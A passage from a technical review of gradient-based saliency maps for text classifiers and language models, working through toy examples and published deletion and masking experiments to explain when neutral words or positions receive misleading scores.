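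In one of the paper's examples, the network gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". "More" is the obvious reason for this prediction, and integrated gradients gave it a score of 0.6609, far above the other words. Its gradient score was −0.0009, smaller in size than those of "shareholders" (−0.0021) and "claimed" (0.0054). The softmax alone can't explain a value so close to zero, because at a probability of 0.53 it only multiplies a weighted average of the logit differences by about 0.25. In a second example, the network had to predict a repeat of the token "ual". The earlier "ual" had only the fourth-largest gradient score, behind "after", "halt" and "news".

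This is the clearest published case of the effect in a text model, but it has two weaknesses. The paper gives one signed number per word, so large entries of opposite sign may have cancelled, and the norms could rank the words differently. The levelling-off is also weaker evidence than it looks. At $\alpha = 1$, the slope of the curve is

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\alpha\mathbf{x}_1, \ldots, \alpha\mathbf{x}_n)\right|_{\alpha=1} = \sum_i \mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_i$$

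where $f$ here stands for the plotted probability. The sum can be near zero because the gradients are small, but also because large positive and negative terms cancel. It can even be zero when the gradient norms are large, if each gradient is at right angles to its embedding.

The paper examined more closely where saturation occurs in an image network. The logits flattened as well as the probabilities, and so did the outputs of intermediate layers. The paper suggests that the gradients for important features are large early in training and shrink only once the network has learned those features well. If that also happens in sentiment classifiers, words such as "superb" would saturate more than "film", which is the unequal saturation that Toy 2 requires. Comparing the gradient norms of sentiment words at successive stages of training would test this idea.

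LSTMs can saturate because their gates use the sigmoid and their memory uses tanh. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on DeepLIFT, names such units as a case where gradients vanish. Shrikumar and colleagues, who later developed the method, tested it on handwritten digits and simulated DNA, not text. In their arithmetic experiments, Arras and colleagues suspected that saturated gates made another method, contextual decomposition, fail at subtraction. But gradient × input recovered both numbers almost perfectly on the same networks, so useful gradients were still reaching the inputs. Saturation somewhere in a network doesn't necessarily make a word's gradient small.

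Toy 2 is a poorer guide to transformers. Their feed-forward layers typically use a ReLU or a smooth variant of it, which is flat on only one side, and each token also affects the output through attention and normalisation. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that gradients can miss important tokens in modern language models too. Their example is $\log(1 + e^u)$, where $u$ is a weighted sum of the inputs and is far below zero. At $u = -5$, both the value and the slope are about 0.007. A large increase in $u$ would change the output, but the present input adds almost nothing to it, whereas "superb" in Toy 2 has already had its full effect. The paper's main experiments compare HETA with nine other methods, but not with the gradient norm, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

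### A correct answer to a different question

Bastings and Filippova distinguish the prediction's sensitivity to a word from the word's effect on the prediction. This distinction implies that a small gradient for the deciding word is not an error, because the gradient measures the response to small changes. In Toy 2, moving the embedding of "film" by 0.1 along $\mathbf{w}$ raises the logit by 0.0997, while the same move for "superb" raises it by only 0.0009. The saliency map correctly shows that the logit is more sensitive to "film", but it is a mistake to read the map as showing how much each word contributes.

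Sundararajan and colleagues (2016) tested whether the pixels with high gradients mattered to a network's classification of a photograph of a camera. Most of these pixels were to the left of the camera or above it. Either the network was using those areas in some way that people couldn't see, or the gradient was a poor measure of importance. When the researchers blacked out parts of the areas, the score for "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966. They concluded that the pixels were irrelevant to the classification. The gradient could still have correctly measured the effect of a tiny change in the pixels' brightness.

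The reply is weaker for text, because a writer can't change a word by a tiny amount. Every edit swaps one embedding for another, often a distant one. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" in Toy 2 moves $s$ from 3 to −3. Multiplying that change by the gradient gives a predicted fall of 0.059 in the logit, but the actual fall is 1.990. If "masterpiece" has $s = 2$, replacing "film" with it gives a predicted rise of 2 and an actual rise of 0.964. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this restriction to local behaviour a limitation of gradients in general. Someone who used the gradient in Toy 2 to decide which word to change in a review would choose the wrong one.

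## Why can neutral words and particular positions receive large gradients?

Saturation lowers the score of a deciding word, but other properties of a network can raise the score of a neutral word even where nothing saturates. Algebra shows that attention and layer normalisation can do this, but no published study appears to show how often they distort a sentiment heatmap. Researchers have measured the effect of position but have not agreed on an explanation.

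### Attention can favour a neutral word

Toy 3 replaces the plain average of Toy 1 with a weighted one:

$$f = \sum_i a_i s_i, \qquad s_i = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{x}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{x}_j}}$$

The attention weights $a_i$ add up to 1. A token gets more weight the further its embedding lies along the query vector $\mathbf{q}$.

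Moving the embedding of token $i$ now changes the logit in two ways. It changes the token's own value $s_i$, which adds $a_i\mathbf{w}$ to the gradient. It also shifts attention between tokens: the weight of token $i$ changes at the rate $a_i(1-a_i)\mathbf{q}$ and every other weight $a_j$ at the rate $-a_i a_j\mathbf{q}$. Multiplying each rate by the value of its token and adding up gives $a_i(s_i - f)\mathbf{q}$. The whole gradient is therefore

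$$\mathbf{g}_i = a_i\left[\mathbf{w} + (s_i - f)\,\mathbf{q}\right]$$

If $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ have length 1 and are at right angles, the gradient for token $i$ has norm $a_i\sqrt{1 + (s_i - f)^2}$. For example, a text of two tokens could have a logit of $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$.

| Token | Attention | $s$ | Gradient norm | Logit without this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.7 | 0 | 0.94 | 3 |
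| "superb" | 0.3 | 3 | 0.70 | 0 |

The word "the" expresses no sentiment, but it ranks above "superb". With two tokens, the one with more attention always ranks higher, whatever the words mean. The attention-shifting part of the gradient has the same length for both, $a_1 a_2 \lvert s_1 - s_2 \rvert$, so only the attention weights can make their gradient norms differ.

But the high score for "the" reflects a real effect on the prediction. Deleting "the" moves all the attention to "superb" and raises the logit from 0.9 to 3, a bigger change than deleting "superb" causes. "The" lowers the logit by taking attention away from "superb", so a reader would be wrong to take its dark shading as support for the positive label.

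In longer texts, attention can also give the deciding word a larger gradient. Suppose that the twelve tokens of "I went in expecting very little, but this film is superb" have equal attention and the same values of $s$ as before. The gradient norm is then 0.247 for "superb" and 0.085 for "film", because the value of "superb" is much further from the average. "Film" would need roughly three times as much attention as "superb" to have the larger gradient norm.

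### Separators, full stops and first tokens

Trained models do give some neutral tokens a large share of attention. BERT's preprocessing adds a separator token at the end of a text and a classification token at the start, whose final vector is usually the classifier's input. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured attention in 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens, each with two separators. Equal attention would give the separators about 1/64 of the total, but they received over half of it in layers 6 to 10. In the deepest layers, much of the attention went to full stops and commas. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) measured attention from the classification token in the last layer. The separator received the largest share in most tasks, and punctuation did in the other three.

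*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020), however, found almost no correlation (0.06) between a word's frequency rank and its attention weight in BERT. Without special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlation was 0.28, so rarer words got slightly more attention. A comma would therefore be a more realistic example than "the" in Toy 3.

Kobayashi and colleagues also showed that attention weights alone overstate how much a token contributes. An attention head transforms each token's vector, multiplies the result by the token's attention weight and adds up the products. For separators, large weights tended to go with short transformed vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so these tokens contributed little information. Their gradients can still be large because the transformation is linear apart from a constant. For a given attention weight, a change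 in the token's vector affects the output equally whether the transformed vector is short or long. In Toy 3, "the" adds nothing to the weighted sum, but the $a_i\mathbf{w}$ part of its gradient has a length of 0.7.

However, the attention-shifting part of the gradient may be small for separators. Clark and colleagues took the gradient of BERT's pre-training loss with respect to the attention weights. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to the separator were very small, so changing the amount of attention to it hardly affected the output. They suggest that heads attend to the separator as a "no-op" when their function doesn't apply to the input. Neither paper measured the gradient with respect to the separator's embedding, so a link between this attention and a dark patch on a heatmap remains a conjecture.

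In language models that read from left to right, much of the attention goes to the first token instead, a pattern called an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) averaged the last token's attention to the first token over 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Outside the two bottom layers, this average was often more than half of the last token's total attention. Removing the initial tokens badly damaged the model's performance because it removed a large part of the softmax denominator, as deleting "the" does in Toy 3.

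*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes the sink to the order of reading, since every later position can draw on the first token, which can draw only on itself. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) observed that the first token's value vectors, which it passes to other positions, are also unusually short. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar effect in Mamba, a state-space model without ordinary attention layers.

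These findings might lead us to expect high saliency for the first word, but the sink forms whatever the first token means. If a different first word would attract the same attention, small changes to the word's embedding may matter little, and its saliency could be low. Researchers also disagree about what the sink does. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes one account in which the sink is a no-op that limits how much information mixes between tokens, and recent work arguing that it holds structured information that affects the output. If the second account is right, a high score for the first token could be justified.

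### Layer normalisation favours short vectors

Transformers use layer normalisation to keep their internal vectors at a steady scale. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and then divides by their standard deviation. (A learned rescaling follows, which doesn't affect the argument.) Multiplying the vector by a positive number $c$ multiplies the standard deviation by $c$ too, so the output $N$ stays the same:

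$$N(c\,\mathbf{x}) = N(\mathbf{x})$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\mathbf{x}$ gives $c\,N'(c\,\mathbf{x}) = N'(\mathbf{x})$, where $N'$ is the matrix of derivatives. With $c = 1/2$, the derivatives at the halved vector are twice as large, so halving the vector that enters the normalisation doubles the gradient but leaves the prediction unchanged. The gradient grows because the same sideways step turns a shorter vector through a larger angle. A step of 0.1 turns a vector of length 5 by about 1.1 degrees and one of length 2.5 by about 2.3 degrees.

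Two tokens could thus have the same effect on the rest of the network while one is twice as dark as the other. The result is exact only for the vector that enters the normalisation. BERT adds a position vector to each word's embedding before normalising, so a short word embedding doesn't guarantee a short sum. Many current language models normalise only a copy of the vector at each step and also pass on the original, which weakens the effect.

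If common words have shorter vectors, normalisation would make them darker. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites two studies that linked the length of BERT's vectors to word frequency, and one of them found the negative correlation this hypothesis requires. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) found that in BERT's lower layers, the vectors of frequent tokens lie near the centre of the distribution and those of rare tokens lie at its edge. But the centre may not be near zero, so the vectors of frequent tokens may not be short. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) points out that normalisation fixes the length of the vectors at each layer, which may make it hard for BERT to use length as a sign of a word's importance.

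None of this work compares vector length with saliency, so the link to common words is still a hypothesis. In the SST word ranking by Arras and colleagues, stop words had the lowest gradient norms. That doesn't refute the hypothesis, because their model was a standard LSTM, which has no layer normalisation. The hypothesis could be tested directly by recording the length of each token's vector just before BERT's first normalisation and checking whether shorter vectors have larger gradient norms.

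### Recurrent networks favour words near the read-out

An LSTM or a simple recurrent network updates a hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t$ at every token and computes the logit from the last state, $\mathbf{h}_n$. The chain rule gives the derivative for token $t$ as a product with one factor for each later step:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf{h}_n}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_n}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{n-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{t+1}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_t}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_t}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}$$

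If the factors tend to shrink the vectors they multiply, early words have small gradients. For example, a network might keep 90% of its state at each step and add the value of the new word, $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + s_t$. In the running sentence, the gradient norm is then 1 for the last word, "superb", and $0.9^{11} = 0.31$ for the first word, "I". The map correctly gives "superb" the highest score, but only because the word comes last.

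With the clauses reversed, the sentence becomes "This film is superb, but I went in expecting very little". "Little" comes last and has a norm of 1, while "superb" is eight steps from the end and has a norm of $0.9^8 = 0.43$. The label is still positive, since "superb" contributes 1.29 to the logit and "little" contributes −0.5. The map now ranks "little", a setup word, above "superb", the deciding word, only because "little" comes later.

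This fading is partly accurate, because early words do have less effect on the network's output. When we moved "superb" earlier in the sentence, its contribution fell from 3 by the same factor as its gradient. The map misleads because a neutral word near the end has a large gradient but contributes nothing.

LSTMs have a forget gate that can keep nearly all of the memory from one step to the next, so the gradient can fade much more slowly. If the gradient shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step, less than a billionth of it remains after the 199 steps between the last and first words of a 200-token review. With a factor of 0.99, 14% remains. In the heatmaps by Li and colleagues, "hate" still stood out seven or eight steps from the end.

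The effect should favour the end of a text in a left-to-right network and the beginning in a right-to-left one, so it can't explain a dark opening in a purely left-to-right network unless the factors enlarge the vectors instead of shrinking them. Arras and colleagues found scores concentrated in the second half of SST sentences. Fading could explain this, but so could reviewers' tendency to put the verdict last. Reversing the order of the clauses in real reviews, as in the example, would help separate the two explanations.

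### Position bias in transformers

Transformers read all positions through attention, so this argument doesn't apply to them. Kamp and colleagues still found a strong position bias in Transformer gradient maps. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on artificial texts of 20 tokens with random labels, so the models had nothing to learn and performed at chance level. Over many texts, an unbiased method should choose each position as the most important about equally often.

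The researchers trained ten copies of each model and recorded the top token in each of 1,000 test texts under six attribution methods. They measured how far the distribution of these tokens' positions was from uniform, on a scale from 0 (uniform) to 1. The table gives the results for three of the methods.

| Artificial texts | Model | Gradient | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
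| "table", "the" and full stops | BERT | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| | ModernBERT | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Full stops and commas | BERT | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| | ModernBERT | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Different punctuation marks, once each | BERT | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| | ModernBERT | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias of the six methods in five of the six rows. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the first position. Its bias towards particular tokens, measured on the same scale, ranged from 0.01 to 0.56 and was less consistently the strongest of the six. The researchers computed the scores with the ferret library. For the plain gradient, ferret sums the output of a standard saliency function over the embedding dimensions, which gives the L1 norm if that function returns absolute values.

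Kamp and colleagues attribute the excess to the gradient method itself because the other methods showed less bias on the same models. The gradient may instead be measuring the model's sensitivity accurately. A model that has learned nothing could still respond most to tiny changes at the first position, even if removing the token there had little effect.

The bias was also less of a problem when the texts contained a signal that the models could learn. In the second experiment, both models learned to detect statements about causes, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) above 0.98. The researchers put the three sentences of each text in all six possible orders, so an unbiased method should favour each position equally. BERT's maps slightly favoured the last sentence, but other methods, including integrated gradients, had the largest biases. The experiment recorded only which sentence contained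 the top token, so it could have missed a bias within sentences.

### Directions that no real word occupies

A neutral word can rank first on the map because the direction of steepest change need not lead to a real word. Suppose that all embeddings differ only in their first coordinate, which is −3 for "dreadful", 0 for "film" and 3 for "superb", the full range being −3 to 3. If the gradient is $(0.1, 1)$ for "film" and $(0.5, 0)$ for "superb", the norms are 1.005 and 0.5, so "film" ranks first. But to first order, replacing "film" with another word would change the logit by at most 0.3, whereas replacing "superb" with "dreadful" would lower it by 3. Most of the norm for "film" comes from the second coordinate, which is the same for every word.

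In *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, Melamed and Caruana (2023) argue that such directions remain after training. In a simple network, each training step changes the first-layer weights by multiples of the training inputs. If no input has a component in some direction, the weights in that direction keep their random starting values. These weights don't affect the output on real inputs, but they still contribute to the gradient. Different inputs activate different hidden units, so this contribution can vary between inputs. Theoretical work that the paper builds on proves that the contribution can be large in two-layer ReLU networks whose data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

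The paper then examines an LSTM trained on IMDB reviews, with 500 words per review and 64 numbers per word. Of these 32,000 dimensions, about 6,000 accounted for practically all the variation. In a negative review of a Steven Seagal film, the ten words with the largest gradient norms were neutral even in context. Melamed and Caruana's alternative discards words with large norms, then keeps the remaining words whose gradients point in similar directions across several separately trained networks. It selected phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". In a malicious PowerShell script, the opening tokens had the largest gradient norms, though they only set up the network connection and other commands downloaded and ran the hidden code.

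These cases are striking, but each is a single example, and the theorem doesn't cover LSTMs. As the paper acknowledges, padding accounts for some of the unused dimensions. An average IMDB review has about 200 tokens, so roughly 300 of the 500 places are empty. LIME and SHAP, which are both based on removing words, picked some of the same neutral words in the review. Melamed and Caruana suggest that these methods share the bias, but the LSTM may actually have relied on those words.

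### Setup words that deserve their score

A word that expresses no judgement can still determine how a later word affects the prediction. For example, a classifier might multiply the value of "superb", 3, by a factor that depends on the verb. If the factor is 1 in "I saw a superb film" and −0.2 in "I expected a superb film", the second sentence has a logit of −0.6 and a negative label. The derivative of that logit is 3 with respect to the verb's factor and −0.2 with respect to the value of "superb". If both quantities change at the same rate with their words' embeddings, the gradient norm for "expected" is fifteen times that for "superb".

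That score is justified because replacing "expected" with "saw" changes the label. So before criticizing a map for marking "expecting" in the running sentence, one needs to check the model. One could replace "very little" with "a great deal" and measure how much the logit changes. If it hardly changes, the dark shading on the setup words is harder to justify.

Other tasks offer clearer examples of neutral tokens that matter. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained classifiers on BERT's vectors to tell whether the object of a sentence was singular or plural. The articles "a" and "an" were among the most important tokens, as English grammar would suggest. Tokens in particular positions can also matter. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that when BERT predicts whether one sentence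 follows another, the classification token draws mostly on tokens around the boundary between the two. Both papers used other attribution methods, so they don't show that the gradient norm identifies such tokens correctly.

### Instructions and reviews in a prompt

When a language model is prompted with a review and an instruction, the instruction often gets the higher scores. In *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) computed the L1 norm of the gradient of the answer's logit for each token in GPT-JT-6B. On SST-2, with an instruction to answer 0 or 1, the average score per token was 0.01259 for the instruction and 0.00309 for the review. Instruction tokens also scored higher on the other four datasets.

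Lu and colleagues call the size of the gap counter-intuitive, since the review contains essential information. They conjecture that the model saw similar examples in training and that the instruction triggers its memory of them. But the instruction is the same for every review, so it can't be the reason one review gets a 0 and another a 1. The model labelled about 78% of the SST-2 sentences correctly with this type of prompt, which it could hardly have done without using the reviews.

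A simpler explanation is that the score includes effects shared by both labels, while the reader wants to know what favors one label over the other. The instruction tells the model to reply with a digit, which presumably raises the logits of both 0 and 1 above those of other words. The gradient of either logit includes this shared effect. Position may also contribute, because the label "ANSWER:" in the prompt comes directly before the model's reply. When Lu and colleagues put the correct answer into the prompt, the average score for prompt tokens rose to 22.32, and in that case a high score was clearly justified.

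One remedy is to take the gradient of the difference between the two answers' logits. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) tested this contrastive gradient norm on grammar in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. In one example, GPT-2 had to choose between "has" and "have" to agree with the subject "report", but the contrastive gradient norm failed to single out that word. Subtracting the logits removes the instruction's shared effect on both answers, but the effects of attention, normalisation and unused directions can remain.

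## Does removing the highlighted words change the prediction?

If a saliency map marks the words a classifier relied on, removing those words should change the prediction. Deletion tests check this by removing tokens in order of their saliency score. Removing any words tends to disturb a classifier, so the analyst compares the result with random removal.

The order of removal depends on whether the classifier was right. For a correctly classified text, the analyst removes the highest-scoring words first, and accuracy falls quickly if the map is good. For a misclassified text, the analyst first removes the words that score lowest for the true class, which should correct the error if those words oppose that class.

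Toy 2, which adds up the tanh of each word's sentiment value, shows how a gradient-norm map can fail the first kind of test. In "I went in expecting very little, but this film is superb", the ten neutral tokens have the largest norms and "superb" has the smallest. Removing the top three tokens therefore removes only neutral ones and leaves the logit at 0.533. Removing three tokens at random removes "superb" one time in four, so random removal would do better than the map on this test.

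### Deletion tests on an LSTM

In 2017, Arras and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the 1,849 SST test sentences with at least ten words. They used the five-class bidirectional LSTM from their heatmaps and deleted up to five words per sentence by setting the embeddings to zero. LRP, the other method shown in those heatmaps, had the largest effect in both tests. On misclassified sentences, choosing words by squared gradient norm did worse than deleting words at random.

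Two years later, Arras and colleagues compared more methods on the same network, this time removing up to three words. The table gives the average change in accuracy, scaled so that random removal is 0 and occlusion is 100. Occlusion is hard to beat on this test because it blanks one word at a time, which is almost what the test does.

| Method | Correctly classified, highest scores first | Misclassified, lowest scores first |
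|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Best LRP rule | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion | 100 | 100 |

The figure of 35 shows that gradient-norm saliency sometimes finds the deciding words, since removing the words it highlights would otherwise not beat random removal. But removing them had only about a third of the effect of removing the words highlighted by LRP.

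The −18 reflects the gradient norm's lack of a sign. The lowest norms fall mostly on stop words, whereas random removal sometimes deletes a word that opposes the true class. The target class also matters, because for a misclassified sentence the scores explain a class that the network did not choose. Arras and colleagues recommend using the predicted class to understand a single prediction.

Together, the two scores are evidence against Toy 2 as a model of this LSTM. If strong sentiment words usually had the smallest gradients, removing the lowest-scoring words first would have taken out the words behind many wrong predictions. Instead, it corrected fewer errors than random removal did.

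### Random masking in Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan (2026) provide the most detailed comparison for current language models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, a revised version of *Grad-ELLM*. They tested plain saliency on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with 2,000 texts each from SST-2 and IMDB.

Their main test masks tokens at random according to their scores, which lie between 0 and 1. To measure keeping, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of retaining its embedding, which otherwise becomes a vector of zeros. To measure removal, the same token has an 80% chance of being zeroed. The two measures are

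$$\text{keeping} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{kept}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{D_{\text{removed}}}{D_0}$$

Each $D$ is the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after masking. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. $D_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero. A good map scores high on both measures, because keeping its top words preserves the output and removing them changes it.

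An older form of this test used the raw scores, which favored methods with high average scores. On IMDB reviews with Llama, saliency would keep about 21 words per text on average, while uniformly random scores would keep about 80. Huang and Chan therefore raise each text's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45, but their square roots, 0.9 and 0.3, average 0.6. Every method then keeps the same expected number of tokens. The researchers repeat the test for a range of targets and report the area under the resulting curve.

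In the main version, the model recomputes its attention after masking. Saliency scored above random on the keeping test in all four combinations of model and dataset, but below random on the removal test in three of them. Huang and Chan also ran a version that freezes the attention weights at their values for the intact text, so that masking a token can't redirect attention.

The paper also includes ordinary deletion and insertion tests. The deletion test removes 5% of the tokens at a time, highest scores first, and measures how often the label flips. The insertion test adds tokens in the same order and measures how often the label still differs from the original. The table lists the score for saliency first, then the score for random.

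| Model and data | Removal, frozen attention (higher is better) | Keeping, frozen attention (higher is better) | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SST-2 | 0.501 / 0.504 | 0.490 / 0.433 | 0.274 / 0.287 | 0.222 / 0.258 |
| Llama, IMDB | 0.309 / 0.309 | 0.624 / 0.582 | 0.168 / 0.177 | 0.136 / 0.172 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 0.891 / 1.031 | 0.498 / 0.485 | 0.283 / 0.290 | 0.209 / 0.265 |
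| Mistral, IMDB | 0.406 / 0.356 | 0.631 / 0.584 | 0.190 / 0.189 | 0.106 / 0.185 |

Saliency beats random in all eight keeping and insertion comparisons. On removal and deletion, it clearly beats random only once, for Mistral on IMDB with frozen attention. When it loses to random in the deletion test, the margin is small, at most 0.013.

Redundancy could explain much of this difference. If a review praises a film in five places, keeping two of those phrases may be enough to preserve the answer "Positive", but removing them leaves three others that support the same answer. Redundancy can therefore explain a weak removal score, but not one lower than the score for random removal. Random removal may score higher because its gaps are scattered over the whole text and do more general damage. Such damage raises the score because the measure counts any shift in the next-token probabilities, even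 one towards words that are neither label.

Other methods also score below random, so a score below random doesn't point to a fault specific to gradient norms. With frozen attention, only two of the eight methods beat random on removal for Mistral on SST-2. In the ordinary deletion test on Llama, integrated gradients scored below random on both datasets.

The results also vary with the set-up. The paper's earlier version averaged three masked copies of each text instead of fifteen, and in that version the random baseline beat saliency for Llama in the keeping test on both datasets (0.557 against 0.420 on IMDB). With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, saliency lost to the random baseline in the removal test on both datasets, but in the keeping test it won on SST-2 and almost tied on IMDB.

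### Keeping a fifth of the tokens

Basu and Chakraborty tested only whether the highlighted tokens are enough to preserve the prediction. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores in the map, deleted the rest and measured how much of the original prediction score remained. They then did the same with 50 random sets of equal size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that preserved less of the prediction score than the map's top tokens did, so a map no better than chance should have a win rate of about 50%. The table gives average win rates over 500 texts per dataset, with raw attention weights for comparison.

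| Model | Gradient, SST-2 | Attention, SST-2 | Gradient, IMDB | Attention, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.0 | 60.6 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| LFM2 | 41.8 | 45.4 | 54.0 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 42.4 | 53.2 | 68.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 46.0 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 55.4 | 68.4 | 91.4 | 94.9 |
| Mistral | 47.4 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek | 40.5 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 84.6 |

On SST-2, the gradient is slightly below 50% for five of the seven models. On IMDB, it is above 50% for five of the seven and reaches 91.4% for Qwen. Text length may explain part of the difference. A fifth of a 20-token sentence is four tokens, so if two of them are neutral words, half the selection is wasted. A fifth of a 500-token review is 100 tokens, so two neutral words waste only 2% of the selection.

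The clearest failures come from Llama 3.1 on short SST-2 phrases such as "tender, heartfelt drama". In three of the four phrases that Basu and Chakraborty list, the gradient selected "a" rather than the adjectives. Its win rate was 0% in all four, so every random set did at least as well. This is direct evidence, which a heatmap alone can't provide, that the highlighted word was not enough to preserve the prediction.

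The results for BERT in the same paper are quite different. On IMDB, the gradient's selection was significantly better than random for 57.4% of reviews, compared with 33.2% for attention and none for LIME or integrated gradients. On SST-2, the gradient's selection was significantly better than random for no sentences, and LIME's was for 11.4%. Short sentences make it hard for any method to do significantly better than random, so the zero is weaker evidence against the gradient than it seems.

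Some of the language-model figures are unstable. Across five wordings of the prompt, GPT-2's gradient win rate on SST-2 ranged from 46.3% to 64.6%, and its accuracy from 52% to 74%. At 52% accuracy, the model is barely better than guessing, so its maps are weak evidence of how a competent classifier treats sentiment words. For French reviews, the paper gives GPT-2's gradient win rate as 14.8% in one table and 49.6% in another, both with 20% of tokens kept. It also lists the method only as "gradient", without naming a reduction.

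### Are texts with missing words a fair test?

The main objection to all these tests is that removing words leaves a text unlike those the model learned from (out of distribution). The model's output may then change because the input is strange rather than because the removed words mattered.

Arras and colleagues trained one-unit LSTMs on arithmetic. On subtraction, occlusion gave the two relevant numbers only 25% of its total score, while gradient × input gave them 98%. The researchers suggest that removing one number disrupted the network because every training example had contained two relevant numbers. Their sentiment test scores methods on a scale where occlusion is set to 100, so a method may score well partly by finding words whose removal disrupts the network.

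Comparing the removal of highlighted words with the removal of random words helps control for the strangeness of a text with gaps, since both leave gaps. But removing the first few tokens can do unusual damage to a language model that uses them as an attention sink. Any map that highlights those tokens would then score well on a deletion test, even if they have nothing to do with the sentiment.

**Soft masking.** Huang and Chan present masking by probability as a way to reduce the problem, since removing or keeping whole blocks of tokens corrupts the text in an all-or-nothing way. The advantage is limited because every token in a masked copy either keeps its full embedding or becomes a vector of zeros, so each copy still has complete gaps. The softness comes from averaging over many copies. Freezing the attention prevents the gaps from redirecting it, but the combination of old attention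 weights and new inputs also never occurred in training.

**Plausible replacements.** Basu and Chakraborty fill the gaps left by removed words with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding tokens that indicate a label. This preserves the text's length but not its grammar. In their example, the kept words "gorgeous" and "seductive" become "gorgeous a seductive an". The model's score for "positive" is 0.78 for the full phrase, 0.72 when the other words are deleted and 0.61 when they are replaced. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%, although the saliency map is the same.

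Whether tokens are deleted or replaced can reverse the result. On e-SNLI, where the model must judge how one sentence relates to another, Llama 3.2's win rate for attention fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement, while the gradient's win rate barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. On IMDB, replacement mostly gave higher win rates than deletion, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves little coherent text. In a small test of GPT-2 on SST-2, the gradient's win rate was 52.8% when the other tokens were deleted and 22.0% when they were replaced with a token for unknown words. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the drop to degenerate outputs and recommend reporting at least two kinds of intervention.

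Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement. They score a prompt token by averaging over every token that could stand in its place:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_v P(v \mid \text{rest of prompt})\, P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with } v \text{ at position } i)}$$

The sum covers the model's whole vocabulary and weights each replacement $v$ by how likely the model finds it in that position. For "this film is superb", replacements such as "good" and "dull" would presumably count for much more than "table". The score therefore compares the word with its likely alternatives instead of with a gap, but it also treats predictable words as unimportant. If the rest of a review makes "superb" easy to guess, most of the weight goes to "superb" itself and the score is close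 to zero. Across eight models and seven prompts, Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero were mostly ones that the context made predictable. None of the prompts was a sentiment task, so these results don't show whether gradient maps of reviews pick out the right words.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) uses a test called Recursive ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"). The test masks the highest-scoring tokens throughout the dataset, retrains the model on the masked texts so that it is used to the gaps, and then repeats both steps. If the scores are faithful, performance should fall faster than with random masking.

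The repetition accounts for redundant words. Suppose many reviews contain both "superb" and "brilliant", and the first map marks only "superb". After that word is masked, the retrained model can still predict accurately from "brilliant", which would make a correct map look useless. When the scores are recomputed on the new model, the method can mark "brilliant" in the next round.

Madsen and colleagues applied the test to four importance measures on eight datasets, using LSTMs with attention and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They found that the measures' faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. This is consistent with the spread in the more recent deletion results, and is a reason not to assume that a finding about gradients on one classifier holds for another.

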